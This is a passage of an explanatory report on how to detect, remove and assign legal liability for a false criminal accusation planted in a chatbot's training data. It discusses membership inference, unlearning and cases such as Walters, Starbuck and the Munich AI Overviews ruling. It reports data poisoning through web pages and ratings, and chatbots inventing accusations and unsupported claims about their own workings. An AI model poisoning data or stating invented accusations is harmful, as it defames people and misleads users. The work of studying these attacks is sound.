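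Repeated documents are easier to detect. When each test used a single research paper, the team detected most of the papers in the training data only after the model had seen them four to eight times. Later fine-tuning and preference tuning left 89 per cent of the average effect in place, so post-training wouldn't hide much of it.

Other large tests also found weak results for single documents. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) introduced a powerful method that compares a text's score with its scores from many models trained with and without it. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models to try the method at a larger scale in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. When each model trained once on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common amount,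 the method ranked a training text above a text not used in training less than 70 per cent of the time. In one test, 287 of the 1,000 texts it most confidently identified as training data had not been used in training. Changing the random order of the training data could also change the verdict on an individual text.

It is no easier to detect whether a model was trained on a particular conversation. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 methods on nine kinds of training data, including chats from the public WildChat collection. The best methods ranked texts correctly 68 per cent of the time on average, and the simplest of these did slightly worse on post-training data.

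A positive result may not identify the right page either. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) showed that the tests often mistake text similar to a training example for the example itself. If fifty blogs had copied the accusation against Ellvig, the tests might indicate that a model trained on one of them had been trained on all fifty, which would make it hard for a lawyer to prove that a particular blogger was responsible.

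Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that the tests work better on collections. Banaei and colleagues needed only 13 matched pairs to detect training on a collection 80 per cent of the time, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. They needed 87 pairs when they used an earlier public version of the model as the reference. An auditor with 250 suspect pages would still need to match each one with a similar page that the model definitely did not train on, and few people have enough unpublished accusations against the same dentist to do this.

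### Markers placed in advance

To prove that a company trained a model on a text, accusers have to show how often their test would give a false alarm. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) explains that outsiders usually can't estimate this rate, because they can't train the same model without the text. One solution is to choose part of the text at random before publishing it.

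The owner of a website could write 1,000 equally plausible marker sentences, choose one by lot, publish it and keep the other 999 private. Later, the owner would rank all 1,000 by the score a model gives them. If the model never trained on the page, the published sentence is no more likely than any other to come first. With *K* candidates, the chance that it ranks among the top *r* is:

*r*/*K*

A first place would therefore have a 0.1 per cent chance of happening by coincidence. The calculation doesn't require a reference model or a guess about what other websites contain.

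Markers have to be in place before the crawler arrives, so Ellvig can't use them to investigate pages that already accuse her. A forum could add a different marker to each of its pages to help show later whether a company had trained on them. Someone could do the same in private chats to check a chatbot company's privacy promises. Finding no signal would prove little, because filters may have removed the marker or the model may not have seen it often enough to learn it. This makes strings of random characters especially poor markers, so readable sentences would be safer.

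### Comparing old and new versions

An outsider can also ask successive versions of a model the same questions. If a version trained before the false pages appeared already produces the accusation against Ellvig, those pages can't have caused its answer. The check is simple, but it only works if the old version is still available and its search is off.

An auditor can conclude less if only the new version makes the accusation. The developer may have changed how readily the model guesses, or added many crime reports that affect what it says about everyone. Banaei and colleagues saw a similar side effect when they inserted research papers into training data. Papers they had not inserted also became more likely under the model, and this general rise was nearly twice the extra gain from inserting a particular paper. Without the uninserted papers for comparison, they would have attributed the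 inserted papers' whole rise to training on those papers. An auditor comparing two chatbots needs a similar baseline, and can get one by testing other people's names.

### Asking about similar names

The most practical test for most outsiders, which needs only the chatbot's answers, is to ask about Ellvig many times in varied wording and ask the same questions about a control group. Suppose an auditor makes up 19 names about as unusual as hers, describes each person as a dentist in a mid-sized town, and asks about all 20 with search off. The auditor words each type of question five ways and asks each version in four fresh chats. The results below are invented.

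| Type of question | Answers accusing Ellvig | Answers accusing the 19 others | Highest for one other name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open: "Who is she?" | 9 of 20 | 4 of 380 | 1 of 20 |
| Direct: "Has a court convicted her?" | 14 of 20 | 57 of 380 | 7 of 20 |
| Leading: "What sentence did she receive?" | 18 of 20 | 285 of 380 | 19 of 20 |

The leading question is useless because the model invents sentences for nearly everybody, and one made-up dentist does worse than Ellvig. A journalist who asked only that question, and only about her, might think the evidence was overwhelming. The open question is far more useful because the model hardly ever accuses the others unprompted.

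If Ellvig's name were interchangeable with the 19 control names, it would have a 1 in 20 chance (5 per cent) of coming first. With 99 control names, the chance would be 1 per cent. The 20 answers about her are not independent, because a model that happens to associate an unusual name with crime will do so repeatedly. It would therefore be wrong to calculate the odds of 9 accusations in 20 independent answers at the control group's rate of about 1 per cent, which gives less than one in a trillion. For the same reason, adding names strengthens the test more than asking extra questions about the same name.

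Even the 5 per cent figure understates the chance of a coincidence if the auditor picked Ellvig because the model had already accused her. Among 100,000 harmless names, about 5,000 would come first in their own groups of 20 by chance. Coincidence would be a poor explanation if 7 of the 9 accusations gave the court and year from the planted pages, while the few accusations against other dentists named various courts. If the details didn't match, the pages could still be the source, since the models in the bushfire experiment often repeated the accusation with a different number.

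Made-up names are an imperfect comparison because Ellvig is a real person with some accurate pages about her. The auditor could add real dentists who have equally small online profiles and clean records that are easy to check. The auditor could also ask about Maria Ellving, who did go to prison, in case the model gives both women the same history. The auditor should turn off training on the chats and avoid rating any answers, or the investigation could give the company more text linking Ellvig to fraud.

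A clear result would show that the model associates her name with a conviction, but not whether it learned this from a website, a conversation or a rating. The test could also miss an effect on the model's recommendations, which don't always match its answers.

### Asking the chatbot where it learned the claim

A patient might ask the chatbot for its source, and it might reply that it read about the conviction in a local newspaper in 2019. This reply is not evidence that the article exists, because training changes the model's parameters without recording which document caused each change. The model writes a newspaper's name as it writes anything else, by predicting plausible text, and accusations of fraud often cite newspapers.

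A chatbot's claim that it never learns from users' conversations is also unreliable, because it may be repeating an old privacy policy or a guess about how chatbots work. The company's records could show otherwise.

A source the model names can still be worth looking up. If the planted pages falsely cited a particular newspaper, the model could have learned the citation along with the claim, and a corpus search for it might then find the pages. When a chatbot has web search on, its links can come from pages it retrieved rather than from training, and the product's software can record which pages those were. Researchers have also trained experimental models to cite their pretraining documents, but this requires changing how the model is trained.

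### What developers have to disclose

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models there to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's template, published in July 2025, companies list their main datasets and the top 10 per cent of crawled web domains, measured by how much content they took from each. Smaller companies can list fewer domains. A blog with three pages about Ellvig would almost certainly fall below the cut-off. A large news site might appear on the list, but the summary wouldn't show whether the company had kept a comment about her.

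In the template, the company also states whether it trained on users' interactions with the model, or on data from its other services. It can give a general description. It doesn't have to publish the conversations, count those that mention a particular person or identify the accounts.

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, while models already on the market have until 2 August 2027. The Commission has been able to enforce it only since 2 August 2026, and can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

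California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released or substantially changed since the start of 2022. Developers must post a high-level summary of their training datasets, including the sources or owners, the rough number of data points, the collection dates and whether the data contains personal information. They must disclose a dataset of user conversations, but again only as a category. The law sets no penalty, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its general law against unfair business practices. xAI sued to overturn the law in December 2025, and in March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend it while the case continued.

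Ellvig's lawyer could learn from these summaries that a company trains on chats, which would make a planted conversation possible, but not whether anyone had planted one.

### Why private logs are harder to audit

A web page containing a false claim usually leaves traces outside the AI company, such as a copy in a web archive or an open training set. A private chat usually doesn't, so an outsider lacks the text needed to run even a perfect membership test.

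The company can also have trouble finding out what entered training. If it removed names before training and kept no earlier version of the data, a search for Ellvig would find nothing, even if the removal tool had missed a different spelling of her name in a rewritten copy. If it deleted the chat after training, it may not be able to trace the example to an account. Keeping every conversation indefinitely would make audits easier, but it would also expose millions of users who had done nothing wrong to privacy risks.

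As a compromise, the company could keep a coded account number and the date with each training example, and store the key separately under strict access rules. An independent auditor could then search for Ellvig's name on the company's own computers and report how many examples accused her, how many accounts they came from and when they arrived. This would give Ellvig a result that didn't depend on the company's word, without requiring the company to hand over the chats.

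## Removing a claim and deciding who is liable

Suppose a company's chatbot generates a claim that Mara Ellvig, the dentist, committed fraud, and she sends the company the transcript and proof that no court ever convicted her. The company could probably block that sentence within hours, but removing the claim from the model is much harder. Courts have only begun to decide how much effort the company must make.

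### Blocking the answer

The bluntest remedy is to filter the model's output. In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off with an error whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". They soon found other names with the same effect, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor. ChatGPT had earlier falsely written that Hood went to prison for bribery, which he had helped to expose, and that a student had accused Turley of sexual harassment, citing a newspaper article that didn't exist. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake, and restored the name within days.

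A name filter works regardless of how the model learned the claim, and a user can't easily avoid it by rewording the question. But it blocks true statements too. ChatGPT couldn't write about anyone else called David Mayer, and Ellvig's patients couldn't get her opening hours. Strangers could also disrupt the chatbot by putting a blocked name on a web page, which could make it stop partway through summarizing the page.

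A narrower filter would block only answers that combine Ellvig's name with an accusation. Her patients would still get the opening hours, but the filter would have to recognise indirect accusations such as "her trouble with the courts", and it would sometimes miss one.

The company could instead add an instruction to the hidden text that comes before each conversation. A general rule against stating private people's convictions without a source would cover Ellvig and other private people. Including a specific correction for every victim would make the instructions very long, so the product would have to insert Ellvig's only when her name came up. Such a correction can work, since accurate information in the prompt stopped the poisoned models in the bushfire experiment from asserting arson arrests. But the instruction doesn't change the model's parameters, so the claim could reappear in another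 company's app that uses the model without the instruction.

### Changing the model

Retraining the model without the planted pages would be the cleanest solution, but few companies would repeat a pretraining run to remove a false claim about one person. Further training on true statements costs less and restored correct answers about capitals in Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, though it can make the model's related decisions worse.

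*Model editing* changes a single fact by calculating new parameters directly. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues treated one layer of a model as a table that turns a key, representing a subject, into a value, representing what the model recalls about it. Their edit replaces the layer's matrix *W* with:

*W*′ = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*)

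Here *k* is the key for Mara Ellvig, *v* is the value that would make the model give the corrected answer, and *C* records which keys the layer usually receives. Multiplying *W*′ by *k* gives exactly *v*, and the *C*⁻¹ term limits the change in output for keys that are common in other text.

The edit guarantees the new value for only one key, and "Dr Ellvig" or a misspelling may produce a somewhat different one. Cohen, Biran and colleagues also found in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) that edited models often failed to update related facts. For example, an edited chatbot might deny the conviction but still advise a patient to find another dentist.

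*Unlearning* is training that makes chosen text less likely. The simplest version reverses ordinary training and raises the penalty −ln *p* on the word "fraud" after Ellvig's name. Since that penalty has no upper limit, training can keep pushing until the model no longer writes sensibly. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by keeping only the rejected answer from DPO:

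L = −(2/β) ln σ(−β*r*)

As before, *r* is the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's current probability to its starting probability. As the answer becomes less likely, *r* falls and the updates shrink. With β at 0.1, they fall to about 18 per cent of their initial strength once the answer is ten billion times less likely than at the start. In a 40-token answer, a drop that large only requires each token to become about 44 per cent less likely.

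Unlearning doesn't determine what the model writes instead. If "fraud" becomes unlikely, the next most likely word might be "malpractice". Ellvig has one advantage over someone who wants a model to forget a true secret, because the company can train the model to replace the false answer with a correct one.

### How often a removed fact returns

The tests closest to her case used invented people. In *TOFU* (2024), Maini, Feng and colleagues trained models on 20 questions and answers about each of 200 made-up authors, then tried to remove the information about some of them. None of the standard methods they tested produced a model that behaved as if it had never been trained on those authors.

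*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tests unlearning on 200 famous people with more than 13,000 prompts, over half of them designed to get round the unlearning. Models that no longer answered direct questions about a person often still revealed the facts when asked to fill in a blank. A company that checked only by asking "Has a court convicted Mara Ellvig?" could easily conclude too early that it had removed the claim.

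Other researchers measured how much they could recover:

- Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, recovered facts that editing had supposedly deleted 38 per cent of the time. Some of their attacks read the model's internal activity, which a patient can't do, but others only reworded the question.
- *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) examined *quantization*, which stores each parameter with fewer digits to save memory. Models retained 21 per cent of the unlearned material on average, but 83 per cent after rounding to 4 bits. Unlearning had changed the parameters so little that rounding largely reversed it.
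- Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the removed facts and tested them on others. This restored 88 per cent of the original accuracy, although nobody could have guessed the second set of facts from the first.

Rounding and fine-tuning are ordinary steps in preparing a product, so a company might accidentally bring a claim back. Deeb and Roger found that facts learned in pretraining were harder to remove permanently than facts added by fine-tuning. If the model learned the claim about Ellvig from web pages in pretraining, that claim could therefore be harder to remove than the made-up authors in *TOFU*, which the models had learned in fine-tuning. None of the five tests used a planted accusation against a private person. All used small or medium-sized open models from 2024 or earlier, so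 newer methods may do better. A company should still keep a filter in place after unlearning and repeat its tests on every version it releases.

### Correcting the pages

Ellvig can also ask websites to take the accusation down. Once search engines have registered the change, chatbots can no longer retrieve the page, and later crawls won't collect it. Old crawls will still contain it, so a developer that reuses them needs to remove the page from its own copy.

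If a site will only correct the page rather than remove it, it should replace the accusation with a statement of Ellvig's clean record, because a model can learn a false story even when a denial appears above it.

### Complaints about accuracy

European data-protection law may let Ellvig force the company to act. Article 5(1)(d) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate, and companies must take every reasonable step to erase or correct data that isn't. The Austrian campaign group noyb has twice used this rule against OpenAI. Its 2024 complaint concerned a wrong date of birth, and OpenAI replied that it could only block certain prompts, not correct such data, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*.

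The other complaint, which noyb (2025) filed with the Norwegian authority on 20 March 2025, is more serious. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, had asked ChatGPT who he was. ChatGPT answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year sentence (Law Society of Ireland, *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim*, 2025). The answer also included true details, such as the number of his children. Nothing suggests that anyone had planted the story.

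By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT no longer gave that answer. The group attributed this to the product's new ability to search the web, so the model might still give the answer with search off. The group therefore wants an order requiring OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model. Such an order could settle whether blocking an answer is enough under the GDPR or a company has to change the model itself.

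That decision has been slow to come, and someone losing patients every week would need a faster remedy. The Irish Data Protection Commission has taken over as lead authority. In late November 2026, 20 months after filing the complaint, noyb still listed it as pending, and the last step it listed was dated 30 June 2025.

### Defamation in American courts

OpenAI won an early American case, *Walters v. OpenAI*. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it wrote that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling from a gun-rights group. The journalist soon found out that the suit had nothing to do with Walters and published nothing. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, partly because a reasonable reader who had seen ChatGPT's warnings wouldn't have taken the answer as fact.

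Walters also argued that OpenAI was reckless because it marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it could make things up. A general awareness that chatbots make mistakes was not enough for the court, which wanted evidence about the particular answer. Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that answer would probably be false.

The activist Robby Starbuck got further in his case against Google, which a judge refused to dismiss on 24 July 2026. His complaint lists 22 statements that Google's AI made between 14 August and 17 October 2025, including invented convictions and accusations of sexual assault. According to the Delaware Superior Court's opinion in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Google does not contend that the statements were true. It argued that Starbuck hadn't adequately alleged that other people had received the statements, that they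 had caused him damage, or that Google had acted with *actual malice*. An American public figure has to prove actual malice, which means that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

To support two of these points, Starbuck relied on the chatbot's output about itself and Google. According to that output, the chatbot had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disliked. Google objected that Starbuck wanted the court to accept the chatbot's statements about Google while rejecting its statements about him.

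The judge accepted both statements for now. Under Delaware's rules, a complaint can proceed if its claims are possible, even if they aren't probable, and she wouldn't rule out that the AI could track its users or examine its own design. Her ruling doesn't make the numbers more believable, because a chatbot's account of itself is only more predicted text. Google's server logs would be far better evidence of how many people saw the accusations, and Starbuck can now ask for them. He also says that two people approached him after reading false claims, but his lawyer conceded that identifying them could become a problem later.

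His letters to Google are a stronger part of the case. The company's legal department received them on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements. If the letters described the same falsehoods and reached the people responsible, he could use them to show that Google knew and did nothing. The court has not yet received the letters, so it doesn't know their contents.

The court's list of statements at issue in Starbuck's suit contains only statements from 2025, after Google had merged Bard, its earlier chatbot, into Gemini. Starbuck uses Bard's answers, which he complained about publicly in 2023, as further evidence that Google had warning. Press coverage has blurred this distinction. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) describes possible liability for the Bard answers.

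A third case also depends partly on warnings. James Keene, an author whose work as an FBI operative inspired a television series, says that Google's AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence. Google argued in January 2026 that ordinary users wouldn't take AI Overviews as fact because of the disclaimers, according to Mealey's (*Google*, 2026). A federal judge in Illinois let part of Keene's suit proceed that September, and Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that he now alleges the false answers continued long after he complained.

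### German courts and the company's own words

A court in Munich rejected a similar argument in May 2026. Two related publishing companies had sued Google because its AI Overviews answered searches about them with "Yes" and then described subscription traps and dubious practices. The overviews had confused the publishers with unrelated firms. The first source listed was a law firm's article that didn't mention them.

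SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) explains that German courts had long treated search engines as intermediaries, which are usually liable for other people's content only if they know it is unlawful and fail to act. The headnotes to the judgment by the Munich court LG München I (2026) classify AI Overviews as Google's own content, which falls outside that protection. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* gives the court's reasons: the overviews used their own words and structure, they made claims that none of the linked pages contained, and the publishers would have had nobody else to sue because no website had published those claims.

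Google said that users know to check AI answers. The court replied that readers may believe a self-contained answer without checking it, and that a feature would be of little use if every statement in it needed checking. Google also pointed out that the text had changed since the complaint and now warned readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious firm. The court rejected this argument too, because Google hadn't given a binding promise and the court thought the claims could return. Each repetition can now cost Google up to €250,000. Google has announced an appeal, according to Security Management.

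Four days later a Berlin court took nearly the opposite view in a trademark case. The applicant had argued that Google was responsible because it controlled the algorithms and created new content (LG Berlin II, 2026). Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) reports that the court instead saw the answers as summaries of other people's websites, and Google as the provider of the technology. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026) describes the German rulings as converging on liability but omits the Berlin ruling.

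| Court | Date | Area of law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | 10 September 2025 | Competition | Liability possible in principle, but the answer wasn't false |
| Hamburg | 23 September 2025 | Personality rights | Rights apply to a chatbot's invention |
| Hamm (higher court) | 12 May 2026 | Unfair competition | Similar duty; Federal Court of Justice may hear an appeal |
| Munich | 28 May 2026 | Companies' personality rights | Injunction against Google |
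| Berlin | 1 June 2026 | Trademarks, unfair competition | Claims rejected |
| Aachen | By mid-October 2026 | Personality rights | Injunction against Google |

The Aachen case is the closest to Ellvig's. Google's AI Mode attributed another professor's criminal conviction to a doctor who had recently left a university hospital. Pfitzer writes that the doctor complained on 28 August 2026, the day he learned of it, and Google replied that it would take no action (*Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, 2026). Google still refused after a lawyer's letter in September. The doctor obtained an injunction within about seven weeks of his first complaint.

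An injunction of this kind doesn't require proof that the company was at fault, so German law is attractive to someone who mainly wants the model to stop giving the answer. American defamation law is less helpful because Ellvig would have to show at least negligence, though as a private person she wouldn't normally have to prove actual malice.

### If somebody planted the claim

No court appears to have ruled on a false claim that a third party deliberately planted in training data. ChatGPT made up the accusation against Walters, the Munich and Aachen answers came from mix-ups, and Starbuck accuses Google itself.

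Ellvig's enemy would clearly be liable for a web page that falsely accuses her of fraud. Liability is less clear if the enemy plants the accusation through ratings, because the enemy would have shown it only to a chatbot. A court would have to decide whether deliberately causing a model to repeat the accusation to strangers counts as publishing it. In either case, Ellvig may never find out who planted it.

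The division of damages therefore matters. Suppose a court put her loss at €100,000 and blamed the enemy for 80 per cent and the company for 20. If each wrongdoer had to pay only its own share, she would get €20,000 if nobody could find the enemy. If each were liable for the whole loss, as is generally the rule in Germany, she could collect all of it from the company, which would then have to pursue the enemy.

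A planted claim would also weaken parts of the Munich reasoning. If a search product repeats an accusation from a planted page, the page contains the claim, and Ellvig could in principle sue its author. Only the point about Google's own words and structure would fully apply. If the model learned the claim in training and the page has since disappeared, her position is much closer to the publishers', because patients see only the chatbot's statement.

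The same distinction matters under Section 230, the American law that protects online services from liability for information that others provide. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion with the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, argues that the law doesn't protect AI-generated content. That view is easiest to defend when a model invents an accusation. If the model repeats one, the company can argue that somebody else provided the information, and Ellvig can answer that the company helped to create the new statement. In *Bouck*, an American court let a claim proceed on the theory that generative tools can make a platform a "creator" of unlawful content, but Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) stresses that the ruling doesn't bind other courts.

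### Before and after the company is told

The case for holding a company responsible from the start is that it chose the data and profits from the answers. It can also cap ratings and test for new accusations, which Ellvig can't do. If liability began only with a complaint, every victim would have to suffer some harm first, and Ellvig might hear of the claim only after patients had left. Companies also can't avoid responsibility by treating a chatbot as a separate person. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts that Air Canada tried this in 2024 after its chatbot invented a refund policy, and a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument. But that case was about the airline's own policy, which it could easily have checked.

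A developer can't check every statement about every person in trillions of tokens, and even a careful one can miss a well-organised deception. If developers were liable for every planted claim regardless of care, their safest course would be to refuse questions about named people, including questions about politicians that have true and important answers. Negligence seems a fairer test. A company that had used sensible limits and tests would have a good defence, but it would have little excuse if it had let one account submit a thousand ratings about the same dentist.

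Once Ellvig has sent proof, most of these excuses no longer apply. The company knows about the claim and can add a narrow filter with little effort. DuckDuckGo corrected the rabies answer within two days of the first press reports. Because the publishers had complained, the Munich court did not decide whether a company's duty to check begins only with a complaint. But it refused to limit that duty to obvious violations. The court reasoned that Google could have compared its overview with the linked pages, even without contacting their authors.

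For a planted claim, that comparison would give the wrong answer, because the linked page would repeat the accusation. The company would need outside evidence, such as a court record or a letter from a licensing board. It is reasonable for the company to ask for this proof, since a dentist who really had a fraud conviction could demand the same correction, but it would be unreasonable to ignore the proof once it is provided.

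How completely a company has to suppress a false claim remains unsettled. The Munich injunction penalises repetition, and the research on unlearning suggests that a removed claim can come back after an ordinary update. A court could reasonably expect a company to block the claim promptly and test each new version of its model for it. Punishing the company for a single reworded answer that those checks missed would be harder to justify, especially if someone else had planted the claim.
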